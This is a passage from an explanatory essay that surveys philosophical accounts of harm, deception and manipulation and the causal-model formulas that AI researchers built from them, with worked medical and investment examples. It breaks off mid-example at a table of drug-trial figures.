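# Formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation built for AI, and what philosophy has made of them

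## The older philosophical accounts and the tools used to formalise them

Harm, deception and manipulation are everyday concepts that are important in ethics and law. Doctors promise to do no harm, courts award damages for it, and consent usually doesn't count if someone got it by deceit or manipulation. Philosophers have been trying to define all three concepts for decades, without much agreement. Since 2022, AI researchers and philosophers writing about AI have proposed exact definitions, many of them mathematical, so that engineers can measure them in a machine or design it to avoid them.

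Many of the newer definitions translate an older philosophical account into a structural causal model, a mathematical model used to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently.

### Harm

Most of the debate about harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held view. The comparison is with how things would otherwise have gone for her, which may differ from how they were going before. The account concerns overall harm. A rescuer who breaks a woman's leg while saving her life has harmed her in one respect (*pro tanto*) but benefited her overall.

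The account is simple, and it explains why death harms the person who dies, which is difficult to explain on many rival accounts. If a woman killed in an accident had good years ahead of her, she would have been better off without the accident. On this account, that is enough for it to have harmed her, even though she is not in pain. The main competitor is the causal account, which Johansson and Risberg describe in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. On that view, an event harms someone by causing her to be in a bad state. This makes the harm of death harder to explain, because the dead are not obviously in any bad state.

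Two kinds of case cause trouble for the counterfactual comparative account. The best-known examples of both feature Batman and come from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Hanna (2015) describes them in *Harm* and tries to answer them.

In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack, but a flaming cannonball would otherwise have killed him a moment later. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that it did not harm him. Most people find that hard to believe. This is a case of preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome that a second event would otherwise have brought about. In a more ordinary example from Carlson, one man punches another and breaks his nose, but a baseball bat would otherwise have hit the victim and hurt him worse. Here the account has the even odder implication that the punch benefited the victim.

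Hanna replies by distinguishing harm in some respect from harm overall. The heart attack harms Batman in one respect, because it hurts and because it belongs, with the cannonball, to a group of events that jointly deprive him of the rest of his life. Hanna thinks it does not harm him overall, because it leaves him no worse off. Bradley conceded that this has some plausibility, since a Batman who knew he was about to die either way would hardly care how.

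Bradley could not accept the same reasoning when it was applied to a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight, enraged by a philosopher named Phil, chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Compared with dismemberment, the choking benefits Phil, so a man could apparently turn his assaults into benefits by being the sort of person who would otherwise do something worse. Hanna argues that if Knight acts freely, the choking should instead be compared with a world in which he doesn't try to hurt Phil at all. This gets the right answer, but someone has to decide which alternative is relevant, and Hanna's way of deciding requires knowing which of the agent's intentions is the most fundamental. Anyone who wants to write the account as a formula faces the same decision.

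The other Batman case concerns failing to benefit. Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley objected, "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

Hanna accepts the verdict and argues for it. The Joker surely harmed Robin a little by making sure he didn't get a present. But the Joker's meddling affected Robin only through Batman's change of mind, so if the meddling was a harm, the change of mind was too. Hanna adds that the account does not count every missed kindness as a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. The nearest alternative may be one where the idea never occurred to him, and Robin is no better off there.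 The argument about the Joker is good, but a reader who is sure that Batman did nothing harmful can use the same reasoning to conclude that the Joker didn't either.

Carlson's own objection rests on the idea that harm is supposed to be something people have reason to avoid, not on intuitions about the Batman case. In the example, a machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. Coin 1 pays the player $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. Coin 2 costs her $2,000 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If coin 1 comes up tails, she wins $1,000, but she would have won $2,000 had it come up heads instead, so the win counts as a harm. If coin 2 comes up tails, she loses $1,000, but she would have lost $2,000 had it come up heads instead, so the loss counts as a benefit. Nobody has any reason to prefer that loss to that win, but a machine built only to minimise harm in this sense would prefer it.

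In 2012, Bradley advised moral theorists to stop appealing to harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote his verdict that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that "other more well-behaved notions" should replace it. Many philosophers, including Hanna, disagreed. Beckers and colleagues thought that the situation had not improved in the ten years since, but instead of abandoning harm, they set out to give it the exact definition it lacked.

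### Deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives several reasons why the dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive whoever looked at it. So would a person who passes on an honest mistake. For example, if Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her, many philosophers would say that she misled Paul without deceiving him.

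The traditional definition therefore adds a condition about the deceiver's mind. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deception has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A lie also requires a statement that is untrue, or that the speaker at least believes is untrue, but a householder can deceive a thief just by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday. A true statement can deceive too. When Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she answers truthfully that her ex has been ill with mononucleosis for a fortnight, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before.

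Philosophers have disputed each part of the definition. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is unsafe, he seems to have deceived her, although he did not believe that what he told her was false. One version of the definition covers such cases by requiring only that the deceiver *not* believe the claim to be true. Another objection is that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver produced. On this view, if Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing in English vampires, Andrew has not deceived him. Philosophers also disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant, for example by hiding a page of the newspaper, is deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception in 1977, and they also dropped the requirement of intention.

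Unlike theirs, most of these versions require the deceiver to have an intention and some attitude towards the truth of the claim. To apply such a definition to a machine, one must either find something in the machine that plays those roles or rewrite the definition without those requirements.

### Manipulation

Manipulation has no traditional definition that everyone starts from and revises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) introduces the problem with an example in which a man called Irving wants Tonya to do something, and giving her reasons has not worked. He might then nag, sulk, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, or get her to doubt her own judgment until she relies on his. People would call any of these tactics manipulative, but it is not obvious what they have in common.

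One suggestion is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) defend this view in *Online Manipulation*, an argument about information technology, where they describe manipulation as the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. The account fits cases where someone exploits a bias that the target doesn't notice, but not a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone, because they know what she is doing and why.

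On an older account, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. If "bypass" is taken strictly, the account excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya is still thinking throughout. But graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation if the word covers any influence other than rational argument. In the philosopher Massimo Renzo's subtler version, the manipulator works through the target's reasoning and exploits it so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. This leaves open whether the reasons that matter are the ones she really has or the ones she thinks she has.

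Robert Noggle treats manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards to meet, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by giving him false beliefs and stirring up baseless suspicion and jealousy. Nagging is again hard to explain, because a person who gives in to it need not have acquired any false belief or misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle answered that giving in is itself the mistake, because the person's will fails and she acts against her own better judgment. It is not yet clear whether this answer will persuade people.

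Accounts based on pressure have the opposite strengths. Writing about medical consent in 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will plainly be upset if he doesn't. They placed manipulation between persuasion and coercion, since nobody has convinced or forced the patient. This account easily covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but not Iago's deception of Othello. Most defenders of pressure accounts claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure.

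Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks at the manipulator's attitude instead. He argues that manipulation is careless influence, whether hidden or open. The manipulator uses whatever method works and disregards whether it shows the other person any reason to go along. Klenk now speaks of indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. Of the five ideas, this one assumes the least about the manipulator's mind. The manipulator need not plan to trick anyone or wish to hide, but must be capable of concern for the other person's reasons.

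Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every kind of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that acts of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary and no feature common to them all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a law against the worst kinds.

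### Why AI researchers wanted formulas

People mostly avoid harming each other by relying on an informal sense of harm, without being able to define it. Beckers and colleagues argue that autonomous systems have no such sense to guide their actions and so need a formal definition. Their examples are a self-driving car, a military drone and software that reads brain scans. They also had the law in mind, since the European Union's draft AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the European Commission acknowledged that people it had consulted wanted the word defined.

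Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, approached the problem from statistics. A standard learning algorithm optimises a quantity such as survival time or cost, which depends on what happens to people but not on why. A patient's death therefore counts the same whether the disease or the treatment caused it. They wanted to measure whether an action had caused harm and how much, and to estimate that harm in advance so that a machine could weigh it against the benefits.

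The claim that machines have no informal grasp of harm was reasonable for a car's steering software in 2022. It fits today's language models less well, since they can discuss at length, and often sensibly, whether an act was harmful. But the case for a formula does not rest on that claim alone, because such discussion does not give designers a quantity to build into an objective or regulators one to check.

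### Structural causal models

Under the counterfactual comparative account, whether something harms someone depends on what would have happened otherwise, and a structural causal model is a way of calculating that. It consists of variables and equations for how each depends on others. Some of the variables are background factors, often called noise, which the model does not explain. Once these have values, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

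Take a neighbour who has promised to water a plant. Let $W$ be 1 if she waters it and 0 if she doesn't, and let $S$ be 1 if the plant survives the week and 0 if it dies. The background factors are $E_W$, whether she remembers, and $E_S$, what kind of plant it is. Assume that these are independent, so that her memory has nothing to do with the plant's constitution. The equations are

$$W = E_W, \qquad S = f(W, E_S)$$

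where the function $f$ is given by the middle columns of this table. The last two columns are two different guesses about how common each kind of plant is.

| Kind of plant ($E_S$) | $S$ if watered | $S$ if not watered | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Thirsty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Easily drowned | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Doomed | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

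The neighbour forgets and the plant dies. Would it have lived if she had watered it? In model A the calculation goes like this:

1. Use what happened to learn about the background. A plant that died without water must have been thirsty or doomed. Those kinds had shares of 0.5 and 0.2, so the probability that it was thirsty is now $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 5/7$.
2. Change the one thing in question. Strike out the equation $W = E_W$ and put $W = 1$ in its place, leaving the rest of the model alone. This replacement is called an intervention.
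3. Run the equations again. A thirsty plant with water lives and a doomed one dies, so the probability that this plant would have lived is $5/7$, or about 71%.

That differs from a randomly picked plant's chance of surviving when watered, which is $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$. This plant's death is evidence about what kind of plant it was, and the counterfactual calculation has to include that evidence.

In model B, as in the first model, watered plants survive 80% of the time and unwatered plants 30% of the time. An experiment that watered half the plants could not distinguish the two models, however many plants it used. Yet in model B only thirsty plants die without water, so the neighbour's plant would certainly have lived if watered. Richens and colleagues stress that data alone cannot settle this kind of counterfactual, because nobody ever observes the same case both with and without the action.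 The answer depends on the model, and so does any measure of harm built on the counterfactual comparative account.

If the plant's kind is already known, the model doesn't need probabilities. Beckers and colleagues mainly use models like this, in which every background factor has a fixed value, to decide whether there was harm. They add probabilities to measure how much harm there was.

Causal models were also attractive because researchers were already using them to study actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. Preemption is a notorious problem there too. Batman would have died without the heart attack, but the heart attack still killed him. When Richens and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the same cases are awkward for both harm and causation, they wrote that to their knowledge nobody had pointed this out, but Northcott (2015),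 in *Harm and causation*, had already used recent work on causation to analyse harm and to defend counterfactual accounts against their critics. Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues added the formal machinery, and Beckers and colleagues use a definition of actual causation to deal with preemption.

### How to judge a definition

Philosophers usually test a definition against cases. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) discusses seven things that Bradley wanted from a theory of harm. One is "extensional adequacy", which means the theory must not imply that there is harm where there evidently is none, or that there is none where there evidently is some. Bradley also wanted a theory to identify what all harms have in common, and not to assume that harming is always wrong. In practice, most of the serious objections to definitions are counterexamples, such as the heart attack and the golf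 clubs, which both challenge extensional adequacy.

The weakness of the method is that people's judgments differ. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars is not harmed. Rabenberg thinks the billionaire is harmed, though not severely. No further fact about the billionaire would settle the disagreement, and Rabenberg admits that he is relying on his own intuitions.

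Rudolf Carnap offered a different standard in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). It applies to explication, the replacement of an everyday concept with a more exact one meant to serve a stated purpose. A good replacement is similar enough to the old concept to take over most of its uses, has exact rules for its use, and is fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it supports many general laws or theorems. It is also as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, and could then say far more that was true of all fish.

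By Carnap's standard, a wrong verdict about the Batman case counts against a definition of harm but doesn't necessarily disqualify it. If the definition yields useful theorems, or helps people build machines that injure fewer people, that may be worth some loss of similarity to the ordinary concept, just as it was worth excluding whales from the concept of fish. P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept leaves the puzzles about the old one unsolved. Bradley might have minded this less than most, since he wanted to replace harm himself, though with better-behaved concepts rather than a new formula under the same name.

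## Harm as a loss compared with a default action

To answer the Bobby Knight case, Hanna had to decide which alternative to the choking was the relevant one. Richens and colleagues leave that decision to whoever is measuring the harm, who names a default action. The harm of what the agent actually did is then how much better off the affected person would have been under the default.

When the outcome has a limited number of possible values, the formula is

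$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

- $a$ is the action the agent took, $x$ is the background that the action could not change, and $y$ is the outcome.
- $\bar a$ is the default action and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have had. The sum runs over every value $y^*$ that this outcome could have taken.
- $P(\dots)$ is the probability of $y^*$ given everything that really happened. Working it out takes the same three steps as in the plant example, so it needs a structural causal model.
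- $U$ is the utility of the person affected. The agent may have quite different aims.
- The $\max$ keeps only the possibilities in which she would have been better off. A possibility in which she would have been worse off adds nothing, instead of cancelling some of the harm.

Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0 in the example of the neighbour who forgot to water the plant. If watering is the default action, the harm is $5/7$ in model A and 1 in model B. If not watering is the default, the harm is 0 in both models, because the neighbour took the default action.

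Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To estimate an action's harm in advance, one averages $h$ over the action's possible outcomes.

### Trading harm against benefit

The first theorem in the paper connects these quantities to ordinary expected utility:

$$E[U\mid a,x]-E[U\mid \bar a,x]=E[b\mid a,x]-E[h\mid a,x]$$

The expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. In any single case, the whole difference in utility between the action and the default counts as benefit if the action leaves the person better off, and as harm if it leaves them worse off. Benefit minus harm therefore equals the action's utility minus the default's in every case, and so also on average.

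A trial can measure the left side, because it involves only the average result of each action. Calculating the two terms on the right requires the causal model. The theorem also implies that an agent maximising expected utility is indifferent to harm as such. If one action has more expected harm than another and exactly as much extra expected benefit, the agent has no preference between them.

To change that, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

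$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

They call $V$ the harm-penalised utility and $\lambda$ the agent's harm aversion. When $\lambda=0$, $V$ is ordinary utility. When $\lambda$ is positive, the agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least $1+\lambda$ extra units of expected benefit.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that such preferences can be coherent, even though the value of an outcome depends on what would have happened otherwise. They define the preferences over the outcomes under every available decision, rather than over the actual outcome alone. On that larger domain, expected counterfactual utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under risk. To someone who looks only at actual outcomes, the preferences may still appear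 to change with the available options.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example in the paper is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

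In the causal model, each patient has three independent traits. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients given treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust, while those given treatment 2 die only if they are allergic.

If the default action is no treatment, expected harm is the share of patients who die with the treatment but would have recovered without it. For treatment 1 this is 0, because robust patients recover on it whether or not they are resistant. For treatment 2 it is the share who are both robust and allergic, $0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

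| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain over no treatment | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm-penalised utility | 0.8 | $0.8-0.1\lambda$ |

An agent with any positive harm aversion prefers treatment 1, as the doctors do.

The multiplication $0.5\times0.2$ is correct only if robustness and allergy are independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients. If no allergic patient were robust, it would harm nobody, since everyone it killed would have died anyway. The recovery rates are the same in all these cases, so, as with the two plant models, they don't determine the harm, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

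The same range applies to treatment 1, because its rates are identical. Its harm is 0 only because the example stipulates that it either cures or does nothing, so we can distinguish the treatments only by knowing how they work. Doctors often have some of this knowledge, since a fatal allergic reaction looks different from a death from the disease. But to calculate the harm, they would still have to know how many of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated.

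When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on the harm. This is safe, but in their own example the bound is 0.2 for both treatments, so an agent using it could not tell them apart. Data about individual patients can narrow the range of possible harm. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people a treatment leaves worse off, given everything recorded about them beforehand. If the allergic reactions occurred mostly in patients who, judging by their records, would probably have died without treatment, the upper bound for treatment 2 would fall.

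### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Another example shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and give her back $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

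An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

The standard remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the return. An assistant built this way never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, even though the trade would have left Alice $10 better off in every possible state of the market. The trade doesn't remove the variance that comes from the market, and the assistant counts all of that variance against the trade. With a small penalty the assistant prefers a bigger bet, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment.

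A harm-averse assistant compares each option with what Alice would have received from the market anyway. Letting the trade go ahead unchanged does no harm, while cancelling it harms her whenever the market would have paid more than $80, so the assistant never cancels. But it still makes the huge bet of multiplying the investment by 20 unless $\lambda$ is at least about 12, because that bet has an expected harm of about $158 and an expected gain of $1,900.

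### Objectives based on outcomes alone

A designer could try to get the right behaviour without a causal model by adjusting the scores, for example by penalising a death after treatment 2 more heavily than a death after treatment 1. This works as long as treatment 2 is the one that kills people who would have recovered.

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action would have given the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that for every objective that depends only on the action, the background and the outcome, there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective leads to strictly harmful actions, even if the agent is retrained after the change. Such objectives include most rewards used in machine learning, even those learned from human feedback.

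An example with two drugs shows the idea of the proof. Suppose 80% of patients recover on each drug, and half recover untreated. In one world, the patients who die on drug A would have died anyway, while those who die on drug B would have recovered untreated. In another world, the reverse is true. The recovery rates are the same in both worlds, so an objective based on outcomes ranks the drugs the same way in both, and in at least one of them it fails to favour the less harmful drug.

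The theorem assumes what the paper calls outcome dependence. For the default action and two others, the best outcome of each must be better for the person than the worst outcome of either of the other two. This is a weak assumption, which in the medical case excludes only people with very odd preferences, such as a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

By contrast, the harm-penalised utility does not lead to strictly harmful actions in any environment if $\lambda$ is positive. If one action has at least as much expected utility as another and less expected harm, it has a higher expected $V$.

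The theorem proves that a bad environment exists, but not that a machine is likely to encounter one. More seriously, the comparison favors the harm-averse agent, because that agent is given the correct causal model of the new environment. The two worlds in the drug example produce identical outcome data, so an agent learning only from such data could not tell which world it was in, whatever its objective. A counterfactual objective helps only if knowledge of the mechanism comes from another source, such as biology or the designer's assumptions.

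The proof also does not fully establish the theorem as stated, because it covers only choices between non-default options, or mixtures that include one. If the agent can take the default, an objective that rewards doing so regardless of the outcome is never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm, the minimum possible. A medical system that never treats anyone would therefore not count as strictly harmful, even though nobody would want it.

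A companion theorem covers agents that maximise the person's own expected utility. Such an agent already picks an action with the highest expected utility, so the theorem concerns only cases where a less harmful action ties with the one it picked.

### The dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tested the method on real data about aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model that predicts improvement in symptoms from the daily dose, based on several randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The default action was a dose of zero. Utility measured only the improvement in symptoms, so side effects didn't count, and "harm" meant that a patient's symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug.

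With no weight on harm, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With a weight of $\lambda=100$, it falls to 17.3 mg. Just below 19.3 mg, raising the dose adds little improvement but sharply increases harm. A somewhat lower dose halves the expected harm and loses only 0.2% of the improvement, and lowering it further cuts the harm by 90% for a 2% loss of improvement.

Those percentages are cuts in a very small quantity. With the paper's parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. This is why it takes a weight as large as 100 to move the best dose by 2 mg.

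The harm figure also depends on treating the random variation in the model as differences between patients. In a model fitted to several trials, this variation often reflects differences between the trials or uncertainty about the average, and neither measures how many individual patients the drug makes worse. The example is better read as a demonstration that the calculation is feasible than as advice about dosage.

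### Choosing the default action and the causal path

Comparing an action with a default offers a simple way to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. In the golf-club case, which Richens and colleagues retell with Alice and Bob, Alice has no obligation to give her clubs away, so the natural default is to keep them, and doing so causes zero harm. If Alice were instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the natural default would be to hand the clubs over, and keeping them would harm him. Bobby Knight's choking of Phil also counts as harm, provided the default is to leave Phil alone.

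The basic formula needs an addition to handle preemption. Suppose that Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and that Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. Let $A$ be 1 if Alice robs him and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be the same for Eve. Then $E=1-A$, and Bob keeps his clubs only if both $A$ and $E$ are 0. Setting $A$ to 0 makes $E$ equal to 1, so Bob loses his clubs anyway, and the basic formula implies that Alice did him no harm.

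Path-specific harm avoids this by counting an action's effect on the outcome only along chosen causal paths. It blocks the other paths by holding the variables on them at their actual values. Here, the blocked path runs from Alice's action to Eve's. Eve did not rob Bob, so $E$ stays at 0 even when $A$ changes to 0. Bob then keeps his clubs, and Alice's robbery has a harm of 1.

Blocking the path is not always the right thing to do, as Richens and colleagues show with a pair of cases that have exactly the same equations:

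- Bob has $2. Alice steals $1 from him, which prevents Eve, a better thief, from stealing all of it.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the theft. Blocking the path through Eve gives that verdict, because Bob would then have kept $2 without the theft, and the harm is 1. The purpose of the shooting was to spare Bob the torture, so Richens and colleagues leave the path open in that case. Without the shot, Bob would have had a worse death, so the harm is 0.

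The two cases have the same causal model, so the model can't determine which calculation to do. Richens and colleagues accept this, and hold that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone says which kind of harm they mean. This is a reasonable response to an ambiguous question, but choosing the path now requires the judgment that philosophers were arguing about, and the formula takes that choice as an input.

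### The allergic reaction

Beckers and colleagues objected to measuring harm against a default action. In their example, a doctor prescribes a standard medication, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her original condition. They say the doctor clearly harmed her. But prescribing the standard medication looks like the obvious default, and under this definition an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm, because comparing the action with itself always gives a difference of zero.

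Richens and colleagues reply in the appendices to *Counterfactual harm*, where they discuss almost the same case: a doctor follows the guidelines, gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. They think the right default is no treatment, which makes the harm greater than zero, because someone who asks whether the treatment harmed the patient wants to know about the treatment's own effects. They agree that it is tempting to make treatment 2 the default, since the doctor was supposed to give it, but they say the default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. They claim only that no action is harmful *compared with itself*, just as a drug has no effect compared with the same drug, and they deny ever claiming that the default is harmless.

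In a later version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues answered that this leaves the definition with too much freedom. If any action can be the default, having a default serves little purpose, and if only some can, there should be a rule for picking them out. Richens and colleagues say that the context of a question usually implies the default, but they give no general method for finding it. The choice of causal paths is also open, and someone could use either choice to get the verdict they wanted.

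The reply works for the original example, because with no treatment as the baseline, the definition correctly counts the allergic patient as harmed. It is less convincing for a machine, whose designers have to fix the default beforehand and can't infer it from the wording of a question about a particular patient. Richens and colleagues themselves suggest a standard clinical policy as the natural baseline for judging negligent medical decisions. A system with that baseline would record zero harm whenever it followed the policy, even if doing so killed a patient with an allergy.

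Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out a different problem with making "no treatment" the permanent default in the expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*. Under that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They conclude that leaving patients untreated would be judged better than treatment 2, even though treatment 2 raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

This criticism of the harm-penalised utility holds only for some values of $\lambda$. Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treatment 2 is the better choice when $\lambda$ is below 3. In the aripiprazole study, however, Richens and colleagues considered a relatively large $\lambda$ appropriate for medicine and used values up to 100. At that weight, an agent that could offer only treatment 2 would withhold it and let half of its patients die. A designer therefore can't choose the default and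 the weight separately, since a weight that is sensible for one drug can be disastrous for another.

### Later versions of the comparison

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the counterfactual comparison but drops the fixed default. It compares any two actions, one of which does better on average, and counts a person as harmed by that action if her own outcome would have been better under the other. This removes the need to choose a default, but the same action can now harm a person relative to one alternative and not another.

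*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also compares a decision with a default, but bases harm on an AI system's beliefs rather than on the facts. It defines the harm a system expects from a decision as the utility the system thinks people would have gained under a default decision, and proves that the system's observable behaviour limits what that expectation can be.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) make the most practical change in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They study software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires her to choose from it. This can raise average accuracy, but it can also do harm, for example when the shortlist omits a rare rash that a dermatologist would have recognised on her own.

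To measure harm under the original definition, one would observe experts using the software and infer what they would have answered alone, which means deploying a system before knowing how harmful it is. Straitouri and colleagues instead observe experts working alone and infer what they would have answered with the software. Averaged over everyone, both versions count the cases in which the expert would be right alone and wrong with the software.

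For the other half, Straitouri and colleagues still need to assume that an expert who can pick the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. Harm then occurs only when the expert would be right on her own and the shortlist omits the right answer, so data from experts working alone are enough to estimate how often that happens. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it is about how one expert would answer the same question under different conditions.

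They therefore also use a weaker assumption, that shortening the list never lowers the experts' *rate* of success as long as the right answer stays on it. This assumption is testable by experiment, but it gives only a range for the average harm. The lower end is the estimate from the stronger assumption, and the upper end adds every case in which the expert working alone was wrong although the shortlist contained the right answer.

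Under either assumption, a designer can set a limit on average harm and find shortlists that stay within it. Straitouri and colleagues tried this on human answers from two earlier experiments and found a trade-off between keeping harm low and making the experts more accurate.

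## The dispute over using counterfactual harm to choose treatments

In medicine, a trade-off between harm and accuracy can lead to deaths, and statisticians have argued since 2022 about whether a rule for choosing treatments should ever accept such a trade-off.

The dispute is over how to express the maxim "first, do no harm" mathematically. In 2022 Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang expressed it as a utility function in which a death caused by treatment weighs more heavily than a life saved by it. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues has the same asymmetry when $\lambda$ is positive and the default is no treatment.

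Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that "harm" could mean two things here. Let $Y_1$ be a patient's outcome with a treatment and $Y_0$ his outcome without it. A treated patient suffers counterfactual harm if

$$U(Y_1)<U(Y_0),$$

so that he does worse than he himself would have done untreated. He suffers interventionist harm if

$$E[U(Y_1)\mid l]<E[U(Y_0)\mid l],$$

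where $l$ stands for the features that his doctor has measured and can use to compare the options. In other words, patients like him do worse on average with the treatment. A randomised trial can detect interventionist harm, but it usually leaves open how much counterfactual harm there is.

Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that the maxim is about counterfactual harm. Suppose two treatments have the same death rate but kill different people. A doctor who gives either one meets the accepted standard of care, even though some of her patients would have lived on the other. Meeting that standard shows that she did nothing wrong, but those patients may still have been harmed, like the patient with the rare allergy. The argument works better against using counterfactual harm as a rule for doctors than against using it to define harm.

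They also warn that more people will generally die if policy-makers use a counterfactual utility. Policy-makers who must limit the number of people killed by the treatment itself, as well as total deaths, sometimes can't choose the option with the fewest total deaths.

Supporters of the counterfactual approach often appeal to American malpractice law, under which courts consider whether the patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's act. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that if courts require certainty about this, death rates are enough to decide a case, because causation is certain only if patients like this one always die with the treatment and never without it. But American civil courts ordinarily require only that causation be more likely than not, and death rates often aren't enough to determine whether it is.

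### A drug that kills some of the men

Mueller and Pearl (2021) had already argued in *Personalized Decision Making* that a decision about one person should depend on how that person would respond, and that studies of people who choose their own treatment can add to what a trial reveals about that response. In a commentary on Sarvet and Stensrud, they objected strongly to the idea that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals, and supported their objection with an invented example.

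In a trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49% of treated patients recover, compared with 21% of untreated patients. The figures are the same for men and women. There are also records of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug:

| | Took it and recovered | Took it and died | Declined and recovered | Declined and died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| Women | 19% | 51% | 21% | 9% |

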